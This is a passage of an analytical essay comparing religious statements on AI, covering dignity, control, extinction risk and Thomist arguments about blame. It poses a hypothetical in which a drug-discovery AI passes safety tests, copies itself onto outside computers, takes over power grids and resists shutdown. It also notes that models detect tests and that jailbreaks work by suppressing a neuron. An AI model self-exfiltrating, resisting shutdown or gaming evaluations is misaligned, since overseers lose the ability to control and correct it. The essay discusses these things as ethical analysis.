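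The bishops of the Church of Greece debated AI on 8 October 2025. *Church of Greece Debates the Ethical and Spiritual Challenges of Artificial Intelligence (2025)* reports that Metropolitan Nikolaos of Mesogaia and Lavreotiki thought AI might be the greatest challenge the Church had ever faced. In *The 10 Proposals for Artificial Intelligence*, Nikolaos (2025) suggested ideas for the Church's position, but they are not binding unless the synod adopts them.

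The Supreme Church Council in Moscow heard a report on the challenges of AI from the chairman of its bioethics commission in June 2025, according to the Moscow Patriarchate's *Le patriarche Cyrille préside une séance du Haut-Conseil ecclésiastique* (2025). The Russian church does not appear to have adopted a document on the subject. RT's *Russian Church warns of ‘Apocalypse’* attributes to Patriarch Kirill the view that AI could threaten human existence. Because RT is a Russian state broadcaster that tends to use dramatic headlines, the article is weak evidence of what he said, and it does not establish what his church teaches.

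### The Riyadh Charter

The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an organization of governments, launched the Riyadh Charter on AI ethics with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority in September 2024 (ICESCO, 2024). Fifty-three member states later approved it unanimously, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). The charter therefore has more political support than any church statement, but its authority comes from states, not from scholars of Islam. The Saudi agency is also responsible for AI in its country and has its own reasons to want people to trust the technology.

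ICESCO's director general, Salim AlMalik, named privacy, human dignity, fairness and solidarity among the Riyadh Charter's values, according to Gulf Times' *ISESCO announces launch of Riyadh Charter on ethics of artificial intelligence*. These four values are general enough that Microsoft or the Vatican could have chosen them. The dangers he mentioned were to human creativity and the originality of research.

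In its *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper for education ministers, ICESCO asks governments to support a framework for AI in education, science and culture that respects "the specificities, values and orientations of the Islamic world". The paper also reviews earlier declarations, beginning with the Asilomar Principles of 2017, which call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". ICESCO therefore had a model for such a clause.

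Muslims have their own reasons for thinking that humans must stay in control of AI. Islamic theologians are generally wary of likening God to any creature, so they are less likely than Christians to start from the idea that humans are made in God's image. Many start instead from the Qur'an's account of God appointing a *khalifa*, a trustee or steward, on the earth. This account emphasizes people's duties rather than the worth they have from being made in God's image.

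A guardian who looks after an orphan's inheritance may hire an accountant but remains answerable for the money. Giving the accountant complete and permanent control would be a breach of trust, even if the investments did well. A Muslim could argue in the same way that humanity may use powerful machines but may not hand the earth over to one that nobody could overrule. This argument would apply even to a benevolent superintelligence.

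Muslim jurists are better placed than education ministers to decide whether it is sound. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of legal scholars from many countries, discussed AI at a session in May 2025. ICESCO (2025) reports that the session covered "Rulings, Controls, and Ethics" and that AlMalik chaired the committee that drafted its decisions. Such decisions carry more religious weight than a vote of governments, though other Sunni scholars are free to disagree.

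### The Port Louis Resolution

Religions for Peace, an international organization of leaders from many faiths, held the June 2026 meeting at which Pillay gave his speech. Its International Council adopted a resolution in Mauritius on 25 June, which the organization published in full in *The Port Louis Resolution* (2026). The council can instruct its own committees, but its demands on states have only moral force.

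Two of the resolution's eleven points deal with AI. The council pledged to raise public awareness and to keep human dignity and the wellbeing of local communities at the "absolute center of digital innovation". It also called on national and international regulators to implement "stringent ethical AI guidelines" that draw on texts such as *Magnifica Humanitas*. Although the council has Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist members, the resolution recommends this papal encyclical by name and no text from those traditions. The encyclical will be of limited help to regulators because Leo left most of the rules for others to write.

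The council based its appeal on the belief that everything real rests on the Sacred and that people are by nature bound to one another, and it called the Earth "a sacred community of life". It did not appeal to the image of God, which would have excluded some of its members. This helps explain why the council objected to AI's use of electricity and water in the same sentence of its resolution as AI's threat to public debate. If a river belongs to the sacred community, draining it to run a data centre is wrong even before people run short of water.

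On this view alone, it is not obvious how bad human extinction would be. If people disappeared and the forests grew back, most of the community of life would survive. The council would presumably still consider extinction very bad, because it also puts human dignity at the centre, but it did not explain how the two beliefs fit together.

The resolution does not mention extinction or loss of control. Before the meeting, Religions for Peace (2026) had warned that AI was spreading without ethical considerations and "with potentially catastrophic results". The council kept the complaint about ethics but left out the warning of catastrophe. It did recall that religious leaders had founded the organization in 1970, at a time of great anxiety about nuclear war.

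The AI panel in Mauritius focused more on conscience. A Zoroastrian moderated it, and the speakers included a representative of the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar, the Cairo institution that many Sunni Muslims respect. Religions for Peace's *Action Over Rhetoric* (2026) quotes an unnamed speaker who asked, "Why do we choose to replace conscience with a mathematical calculation?" The panel wanted an ethical framework to act as both "a brake" and "a compass". Most religious texts on AI offer moral guidance, but few specify who would restrain the technology.

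### Jews, Buddhists, Hindus and Sikhs

This section covers no official text that a rabbinical, Buddhist, Hindu or Sikh body issued in its own name, though such texts may well exist. Leaders from all four religions have signed the Rome Call, and some have taken part in the work of Religions for Peace. But a joint text contains only what everyone could accept, and leaves out the beliefs that might lead to different conclusions.

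In *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026), Rabbi David Rosen urged religious leaders to help shape AI. Rosen is a co-president of Religions for Peace and has worked on an ethical framework for AI, but he was giving his own opinion.

A rabbinical court considering the dangers of advanced AI would share with Christians the belief that humans are made in the image of God, but it would also have a large body of law about danger. Jewish law allows people to break the Sabbath to save a life, even when they are not sure that anyone's life is at risk. If a wall collapses on the Sabbath and someone might be underneath, the neighbours must dig. A rabbi could use this rule to argue for precautions against a catastrophe that most experts consider unlikely. The usual Christian test, whether a technology respects human dignity, gives less guidance about uncertain dangers.

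Buddhists and Christians differ about which beings deserve moral concern. Buddhists are concerned with the suffering of sentient beings, including animals and, in traditional teaching, gods and ghosts. Whether a machine deserves compassion would therefore depend on whether it can suffer, not on whether it is human or made by God. A Buddhist council convinced that an AI system felt pain would have reason to protect it. Leo XIV argues against rights for machines and believes they feel no pain, but even if a machine could suffer, he would not consider it to be made in the image of God.

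Human survival still matters within this wider concern. Buddhists traditionally consider a human birth rare and precious, because people are in a better position than animals or gods to reach liberation from suffering. One scripture compares the chance of being born human to the chance that a blind turtle, which surfaces once a century, will put its head through a yoke drifting on the ocean. If AI killed everyone, other beings would also lose the opportunity to be born human.

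Many Hindu schools teach that the same divine self is present in every living being, and Sikhs believe that God's light is in everyone. Both beliefs give a reason to protect human life without making its value depend on intelligence. A Hindu or Sikh body writing about AI would still have to decide whether a machine could be alive in the relevant sense, because neither belief settles that.

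## How the statements compare on dignity, control and extinction

Religious writers agree much more about human dignity than about who should control AI or whether it could end humanity.

| Document | Date and rank | Ground of human dignity | Who should control AI | Existential risk | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Statement of Principles | 2019, statement by individuals | Image of God | Humans, who may never hand governing authority to AI | Not mentioned | Human oversight or review of lethal force |
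| Rome Call | 2020, voluntary pledge | Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Left vague | Not mentioned | Six principles and a duty of explanation |
| Southern Baptist resolution | 2023, non-binding vote | Image of God | Leaders who show care and discernment | Not mentioned | Honest use, and rules that put dignity at the centre |
| Francis's Peace Day message | 2024, papal message | Image of God | States, through a treaty | Mentioned only for technology in general | A binding treaty on AI |
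| *Antiqua et Nova* | January 2025, doctrinal note | Image of God | People and institutions at every level of society | Named, in the section on war | No use of autonomous weapons, and strict scrutiny of military AI |
| Letter to Trump | May 2025, open letter | None given | The United States, with an advisory council | Named, in a quotation from Sam Altman | No smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control |
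| *Fraternity in the age of AI* | September 2025, appeal by individuals | None given | Humans, under a treaty with an enforcement body | Not named | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025, secular open letter with some religious signatories | None given | Left open | Named, in the introductory note | A prohibition on superintelligence with nearly the same two conditions |
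| *Magnifica Humanitas* | May 2026, encyclical | Image of God | Society as a whole, not a few companies | Not mentioned | "Disarmed" AI, and human control of lethal decisions |
| Port Louis Resolution | June 2026, non-binding interfaith vote | The Sacred, and the bonds between people | National and international regulators | Not mentioned | Strict ethical guidelines |

The statements that most clearly oppose building uncontrollable AI mostly don't explain why human beings matter. The letter to Trump, the September appeal and the October statement would each prohibit building some AI systems, but none gives a basis for human dignity. Writers who base human dignity on the image of God usually ask for rules about how people use AI. The difference probably comes from who signed rather than from theology, since a group that includes atheists can agree on a ban more easily than on a religious basis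 for dignity. A separate statement, signed by Jewish and Christian leaders in Rome in October 2025, includes both the image of God and a red line against superintelligence.

The encyclical has the most authority of the ten statements, but Leo XIV does not discuss extinction in it. Official Catholic teaching on the subject comes mainly from one paragraph of the Vatican note.

Other people who have compared religious statements on AI have mostly looked for common ground. For *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm*, published in Public Square Magazine, a writer with a background in interfaith work first asked Claude what various religions had said about AI and found some of its answers wrong. The article concludes that the traditions share a concern that technology must serve human beings and not replace them. This summary is fair, but the directors of almost any AI company would also agree with it.

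*A Christian Ethic for AI?*, a thesis at Baylor University, examines whether there could be a distinctly Christian framework for designing and using AI. It compares the 2019 evangelical statement, which is connected with the Southern Baptist Convention, and the Rome Call, which is connected with the Catholic Church. The pair is awkward for this purpose because the drafters of the Rome Call deliberately left God out. Neither document discusses loss of control, so the comparison also can't show how the two churches differ on it.

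The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (2026) takes its questions from the US government, which wanted the G20 to speed up the adoption of new technology. One is how faith communities can help the poor and vulnerable benefit from it. That's a good question, but someone who starts with it is likely to compare religions on fairness before human survival.

### A takeover that nobody intended

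A hypothetical case shows differences that these comparisons miss. Suppose a company trains a superintelligent system to discover medicines. The company's directors are honest, no criminal gets hold of the system, and it passes every safety test. It then copies itself onto computers that the company doesn't own so that it can do more research without interruption. Within a month it controls the power grids and payment systems of most countries, and engineers have tried and failed to switch it off, but it has not killed anyone so far.

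None of the religious writers discussed exactly this case. In the table, "stated" means the text covers the point in general terms, and "inferred" means the answer is deduced from something else in the text.

| Text | Could this happen? | Who is responsible? | What should people have done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Statement of Principles | Inferred: yes, since the signers expected AI to far surpass many human abilities | Stated: only humans | Inferred: never give the system powers of government |
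| Rome Call | No basis for an answer | Inferred: whoever designed and deployed the system | Inferred: make sure that it works reliably |
| Francis's G7 speech | Inferred: yes, since he said advanced AI will not be fully under its users' or programmers' control | Inferred: humans | Stated: keep control over the choices that machines make |
| *Antiqua et Nova* | Inferred: yes, since it warns in separate places of weakening control and of a threat to humanity's survival | Stated: the human decision-makers, including users | Inferred: make sure of control before letting the system learn more independently |
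| Letter to Trump | Stated: yes | Not discussed | Stated: not build it |
| *Fraternity in the age of AI* | Inferred: yes, since the drafters wanted a law against uncontrollable systems | Stated: people and organizations | Stated: wait for consensus and consent |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Inferred: yes, since Leo wrote that even developers have a limited understanding of AI | Stated: people who can justify, correct and repair what the system does | Inferred: slow the project down, and never hand an irreversible decision to a machine |

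The Southern Baptist resolution and the Port Louis Resolution call for care but are too general to answer any of the three questions.

The Vatican departments come closer to describing the takeover than any other Catholic drafters, but some of what they wrote conflicts with that idea. In paragraph 102 they call AI "an extension of human power", like any tool, and an extension of someone's power does not normally cut off the electricity against that person's wishes. Footnote 7 adds that their terms for what AI does are figurative, so when they say in paragraph 101 that the technology could "act" in ways that threaten humanity, they do not mean that it would act as a person does. Engineers whom an AI system had locked out of a power station would face the same problem whether or not it acted as a person does.

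### Blame without bad intentions

Almost all these writers hold that only humans can be responsible, and the Vatican departments assign responsibility to the widest range of people. In paragraph 46 they write that people who follow an AI system's results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". By that standard, a hospital that paid for the medicines and let the system run its laboratories would share the blame with the company. But it is not obvious what they would be blamed for, because everyone involved meant well.

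In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), the philosopher Stefan Riedener draws an answer from the writings of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who shaped much of Catholic moral teaching. Riedener points out that, for Aquinas, someone who kills by accident without taking "due care" is "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide". Riedener's example is a driver who races over a pedestrian crossing to get to a faculty meeting on time.

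Aquinas allowed people to cause harm they foresee but don't intend, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. Catholic moralists call this the doctrine of double effect. On Riedener's reading, the good has to be large enough to justify the harm, and there must be no safer way to achieve it. The company could say its medicines would save millions of lives. But if weaker systems that people can control would find most of the same medicines, the company has no excuse for building a stronger one. If they wouldn't, the case is harder, since patients would die during the wait. Riedener thinks precautions would sacrifice very little of the benefit. That is truer of safety research than of a ban lasting decades.

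A director might also quote Aquinas's remark that bad consequences do not make an act worse if they follow "by accident and seldom". Riedener thinks Aquinas was wrong. Throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they kill a passer-by only 5% of the time. The example fits AI well, because the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger has put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The example would be much less convincing if the chance were one in a billion.

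The company's best defence is that its system passed every test. Whether this amounts to due care depends on what the directors knew about the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If the directors knew this, a perfect score should not have reassured them much.

### Would public debate have prevented it?

Leo objected in the encyclical to a few companies choosing an AI system's values in private. His objection holds even if alignment works perfectly, as the Turin ethicist Steven Umbrello stresses in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment* (2026). But meeting it would not have prevented the takeover. Even if a parliament had debated and approved every value the medicine company chose for its system, the system would still have seized the power grids, because it didn't follow those values.

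Umbrello also claims that AI companies' own research confirms Leo's criticism, but most of his examples support the other worry. Apple researchers found that they could make language models answer harmful requests by suppressing a single artificial neuron. Another group, including Anthropic researchers, trained a model to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. These results are reasons to doubt that developers can give a model the values chosen for it, regardless of who chooses them.

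His best example is about who decides. The Anthropic Institute reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into the company's own software. As AI does more of the work of building AI, fewer people can object to how it turns out. The takeover also becomes more plausible, since a system that helps build its successor could influence it. The institute endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown, provided companies could verify each other's compliance, which they do not yet have the means to do.

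### Can a machine that doesn't think be dangerous?

Haggstrom thinks Leo left extinction out of the encyclical because of the view he states in paragraph 99, that machines imitate intelligence but do not understand what they produce. Haggstrom calls this "intelligence denial" and suggests that someone who believes it could easily assume that no AI will ever be capable enough to threaten humanity's place. He sees the same pattern among secular critics who say that a chatbot only predicts the next word.

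The reasoning he has in mind would go roughly like this:

1. AI systems only imitate intelligence.
2. Something that only imitates intelligence will always be worse than humans at the skills that bring power, such as planning and persuading.
3. A system that is worse than humans at those skills cannot take control from them.
4. So nobody needs to worry that AI will take control.

The mistake is in the second step. To take over, a system has to produce plans that work, aim at something its makers did not want, and act faster than people can stop it. It doesn't have to be conscious or understand anything in Leo's sense. A heat-seeking missile understands nothing about aircraft but can still shoot one down. Pilots can fool a simple missile with flares, but engineers can build one that ignores flares without giving it any understanding of aircraft.

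The Vatican departments accept everything the warning requires. Even where they set out AI's limits, they describe it as "performing tasks, achieving goals, or making decisions" (paragraph 30). They also take from Aquinas a distinction within human intelligence between *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement (paragraph 14). They do not apply this distinction to machines. A Catholic could say that AI copies the results of *ratio* and has no *intellectus*, but AI could still plan a cyberattack if it copied step-by-step reasoning well enough.

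Someone could defend the second step by arguing that real skill requires real understanding. Perhaps a machine that has never loved or feared anyone will always misjudge people, so its plans will fail when they depend on what people do. This is a respectable hypothesis about what machines can do, so tests can refute it. In a June 2026 study, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. If a machine does persuade and plan better than people, a defender of the hypothesis has to say either that it understands or that understanding wasn't necessary, and the machine is no safer in either case.

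Part of paragraph 99 even makes the danger look worse. Leo XIV writes that machines have no moral conscience and don't judge good and evil. A general ordered to starve a city may refuse because the order horrifies him. If Leo is right, no such horror would stop a machine, and people would have to rely entirely on its training and the barriers they had built around it.

Several religious writers have in fact denied that machines think or judge and still taken extinction seriously:

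- The Vatican departments wrote that AI does not have "the ability to think" (paragraph 12) and that the danger to humanity's survival "demands serious attention" (paragraph 101).
- Jerry Pillay of the World Council of Churches said that machines can never acquire moral reasoning, in the same speech in which he mentioned existential risks.
- Leo himself told reporters in September 2026 that AI must not reach a point where it could destroy humanity. A month later he repeated that machines feel neither joy nor pain.

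The 2019 evangelical statement denies that AI can be a moral agent and predicts that it will far surpass many human abilities, but does not mention extinction.

These cases show that the two beliefs are compatible. They don't fully answer Haggstrom, because he was guessing at the reason for a gap in one document, and people often move from one belief to another that doesn't follow from it. But if he were right about religious texts in general, those that deny machine intelligence most firmly should say the least about extinction. *Antiqua et Nova* has the longest argument that machines don't think, yet it contains the plainest warning of any Vatican text. The Port Louis Resolution doesn't mention extinction either, even though it offers no theory of machine intelligence. Ten documents are too few to prove much, but they don't show the pattern he would expect.

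Haggstrom respects Pope Leo's view more than the secular version of it. He says secular critics argue that a system made of simple parts can't be intelligent, and he answers that the human brain consists of atoms mindlessly bumping into each other. Leo can reply that people also have immortal souls, which Haggstrom doesn't believe but calls a coherent worldview. People can decide how much to worry about AI without settling that disagreement, because a soul might explain why people understand things without determining what a machine that lacks one can do.

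### Why extinction would be bad

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible for a machine to kill eight billion people, but philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad for any further reason. Some think it would be bad only because of what happens to the people who die. Others think the loss of everything that would have come afterwards adds to the harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%.

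The two views differ most clearly when nobody dies early. Suppose AI companions become so pleasant that people gradually stop having children, and the last human dies contentedly at 95. Someone who cares about the lost future would call this a disaster, but someone who cares only about people dying early would have no objection.

A text that appeals only to human dignity seems to imply that extinction is wrong because it kills people, rather than because it prevents future generations. If every person has equal worth, killing eight billion people is eight billion separate wrongs, but people who are never conceived have no dignity to violate. This is an inference, but it fits the September appeal, which invokes dignity and gives no further account of what humanity is for. It also fits paragraph 101 of the Vatican note, which includes both "the survival of entire regions" and that of humanity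 in one definition of existential risk, then laments the killing of civilians and children. If the drafters had been thinking of the lost future, they would probably have treated the end of a region and the end of humanity as different kinds of loss.

By contrast, the Nobel laureates and AI researchers who met at Castel Gandolfo declared that the survival of future generations is at stake along with our own. The Hiroshima Appeal expresses a similar concern for "the sustainability of the human race", which depends on future generations.

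#### Counting the people who would never live

Secular writers often count the future lives that extinction would prevent. Riedener imagines humanity surviving for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living to 100. That makes 100 million billion lives. If they all count equally, an action that raises the chance of survival by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a billion people for certain.

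Riedener doesn't base his own argument on this calculation. He thinks Christian charity is more about making existing people happy than about creating more happy people. None of the religious documents contains such a calculation. It would be strange for most Christians and Jews to value people by adding them up, since they hold that each person has infinite or incomparable worth.

Latter-day Saints may be an exception to this distinction. They believe that God's spirit children exist before birth and come to earth to receive bodies. If so, the people who would never be born after an extinction already exist, and they would lose the earthly life they were waiting for. The church has not made this argument about AI, but it seems to follow from the church's teaching. Buddhists could make a similar argument about the beings who would lose the chance of a human birth.

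#### The end of a calling

Riedener finds three reasons in Aquinas why it would be bad for humanity to wipe itself out, apart from the wrong of the killings.

The first reason starts from human nature. Aquinas thought that God's plan for people shows in their natural inclinations, including the inclination to have and raise children. Individuals may remain celibate, as priests and nuns do, because the duty belongs to humanity as a group. If humanity died out, it would permanently fail at this and at everything else God meant it to do. This reason applies even to the people who die contentedly with their AI companions. Riedener admits that not all Christians have thought this way. Saint Paul wrote that he wished everyone were unmarried like him, and the medieval Cathars considered having children an evil.

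Another reason is pride, which for Aquinas meant reaching for powers that belong to God, including the power to decide who lives and dies. If AI killed us, it would be because we had overestimated our control over something we made. Of the three reasons, this is the closest to the encyclical, in which Leo condemns the pride of the builders of Babel. But pride is a fault in the people who took the risk, and it doesn't explain what is bad about a world without people.

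Riedener's remaining reason does explain it. For Aquinas, humans are the only bodily creatures made in God's image. A utilitarian would say that a world full of flourishing people contains much more happiness than a world with one lizard basking in the sun, whereas Aquinas would say that the second world has lost a whole kind of goodness. A Christian might answer that the dead live on with God, so the image would disappear only from the earth. Riedener mentions this belief but leaves it for others to work out.

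The documents contain material for all three reasons, though their drafters did not use it for this purpose. The Vatican departments describe human beings as called to cultivate and care for the world (paragraph 24), and call technological progress part of God's plan for creation (paragraph 117). The 2019 evangelicals wrote that God gave humans dominion over the earth. In his encyclical, Leo XIV writes of human effort that cooperates with God for the good (paragraph 2). Presumably all of them would regard extinction as the end of a task as well as a mass killing. The medicine company's system would stop that task without killing anyone, because people who have permanently lost control of the earth can't take care of it.

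In the earlier encyclical *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis quoted Benedict XVI's statement that the Church "must above all protect mankind from self-destruction". *Pope Francis, the Encyclical Laudato Si, Ethics, and Existential Risk*, from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, concluded that the Church was now officially committed to protecting humankind from extinction. That goes a little too far, because popes often mean moral self-destruction. Still, the words "above all" make the statement a better quotation for a Catholic campaigner than anything in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

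#### How strong the duty is

Riedener concludes that preventing extinction is a stricter duty for Christians than helping the poor. Charity leaves people some choice about whom to help and how much, and lets them put those close to them first, but the duty not to kill through carelessness allows neither. A company couldn't make up for a reckless experiment by giving money to a hospital, and the duty is the same whether the victims would die next month or in a thousand years.

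This is convincing about the company, but less so about everyone else. A parish in rural Peru that has never trained an AI model already fulfils the duty not to endanger humanity with AI. Riedener avoids this problem by treating humanity as a single agent that is taking the risk together, an assumption he admits is controversial. Without that assumption, the parish may still have good reasons to support limits on AI, but they would be reasons of charity or citizenship, which it would have to weigh against the needs of its neighbours.

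### Would machine successors count as a loss?

Suppose the medicine company's system eventually kills everyone and then spreads to other planets, where it proves theorems and composes music. Some people would deny that this is the worst kind of outcome. Riedener begins with Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which includes a threat of "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life". A machine that came from Earth and survived us might count as such life. Two people can therefore agree that extinction must not happen but disagree about whether this outcome would count as extinction.

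Riedener leaves open whether replacing humanity would be a loss. He asks whether people who turned themselves into a higher, non-human intelligence would have failed to preserve their species or perfected their ingenuity, and whether the universe would lose its most valuable part or gain "a more perfect form of reason".

Most of the religious texts imply that machines, however intelligent, could not make up for the loss of humanity. The Southern Baptists base human worth on a status God gave people, not on what people can do, so a machine could not earn that status through any achievement. Latter-day Saints would say that a machine is not a child of God. Leo wrote that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed". He was criticizing transhumanism, but his statement also applies to machines replacing humanity.

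The answer is less certain for a strict follower of Aquinas, who located the image of God in the intellect. If a machine had an intellect, it might bear the image too, and part of what makes creation good would survive us. The Vatican departments can avoid this conclusion because they hold that AI cannot think, and because they include the body and the capacity to love in what makes a human being rational. Their denial of machine thought does not help us judge whether AI could kill us, but it matters a great deal to whether anything of value would be left afterwards. A Catholic who came to believe that machines understand and love would still think it wrong to let them kill everyone, but would need a new argument that they could not inherit humanity's place.
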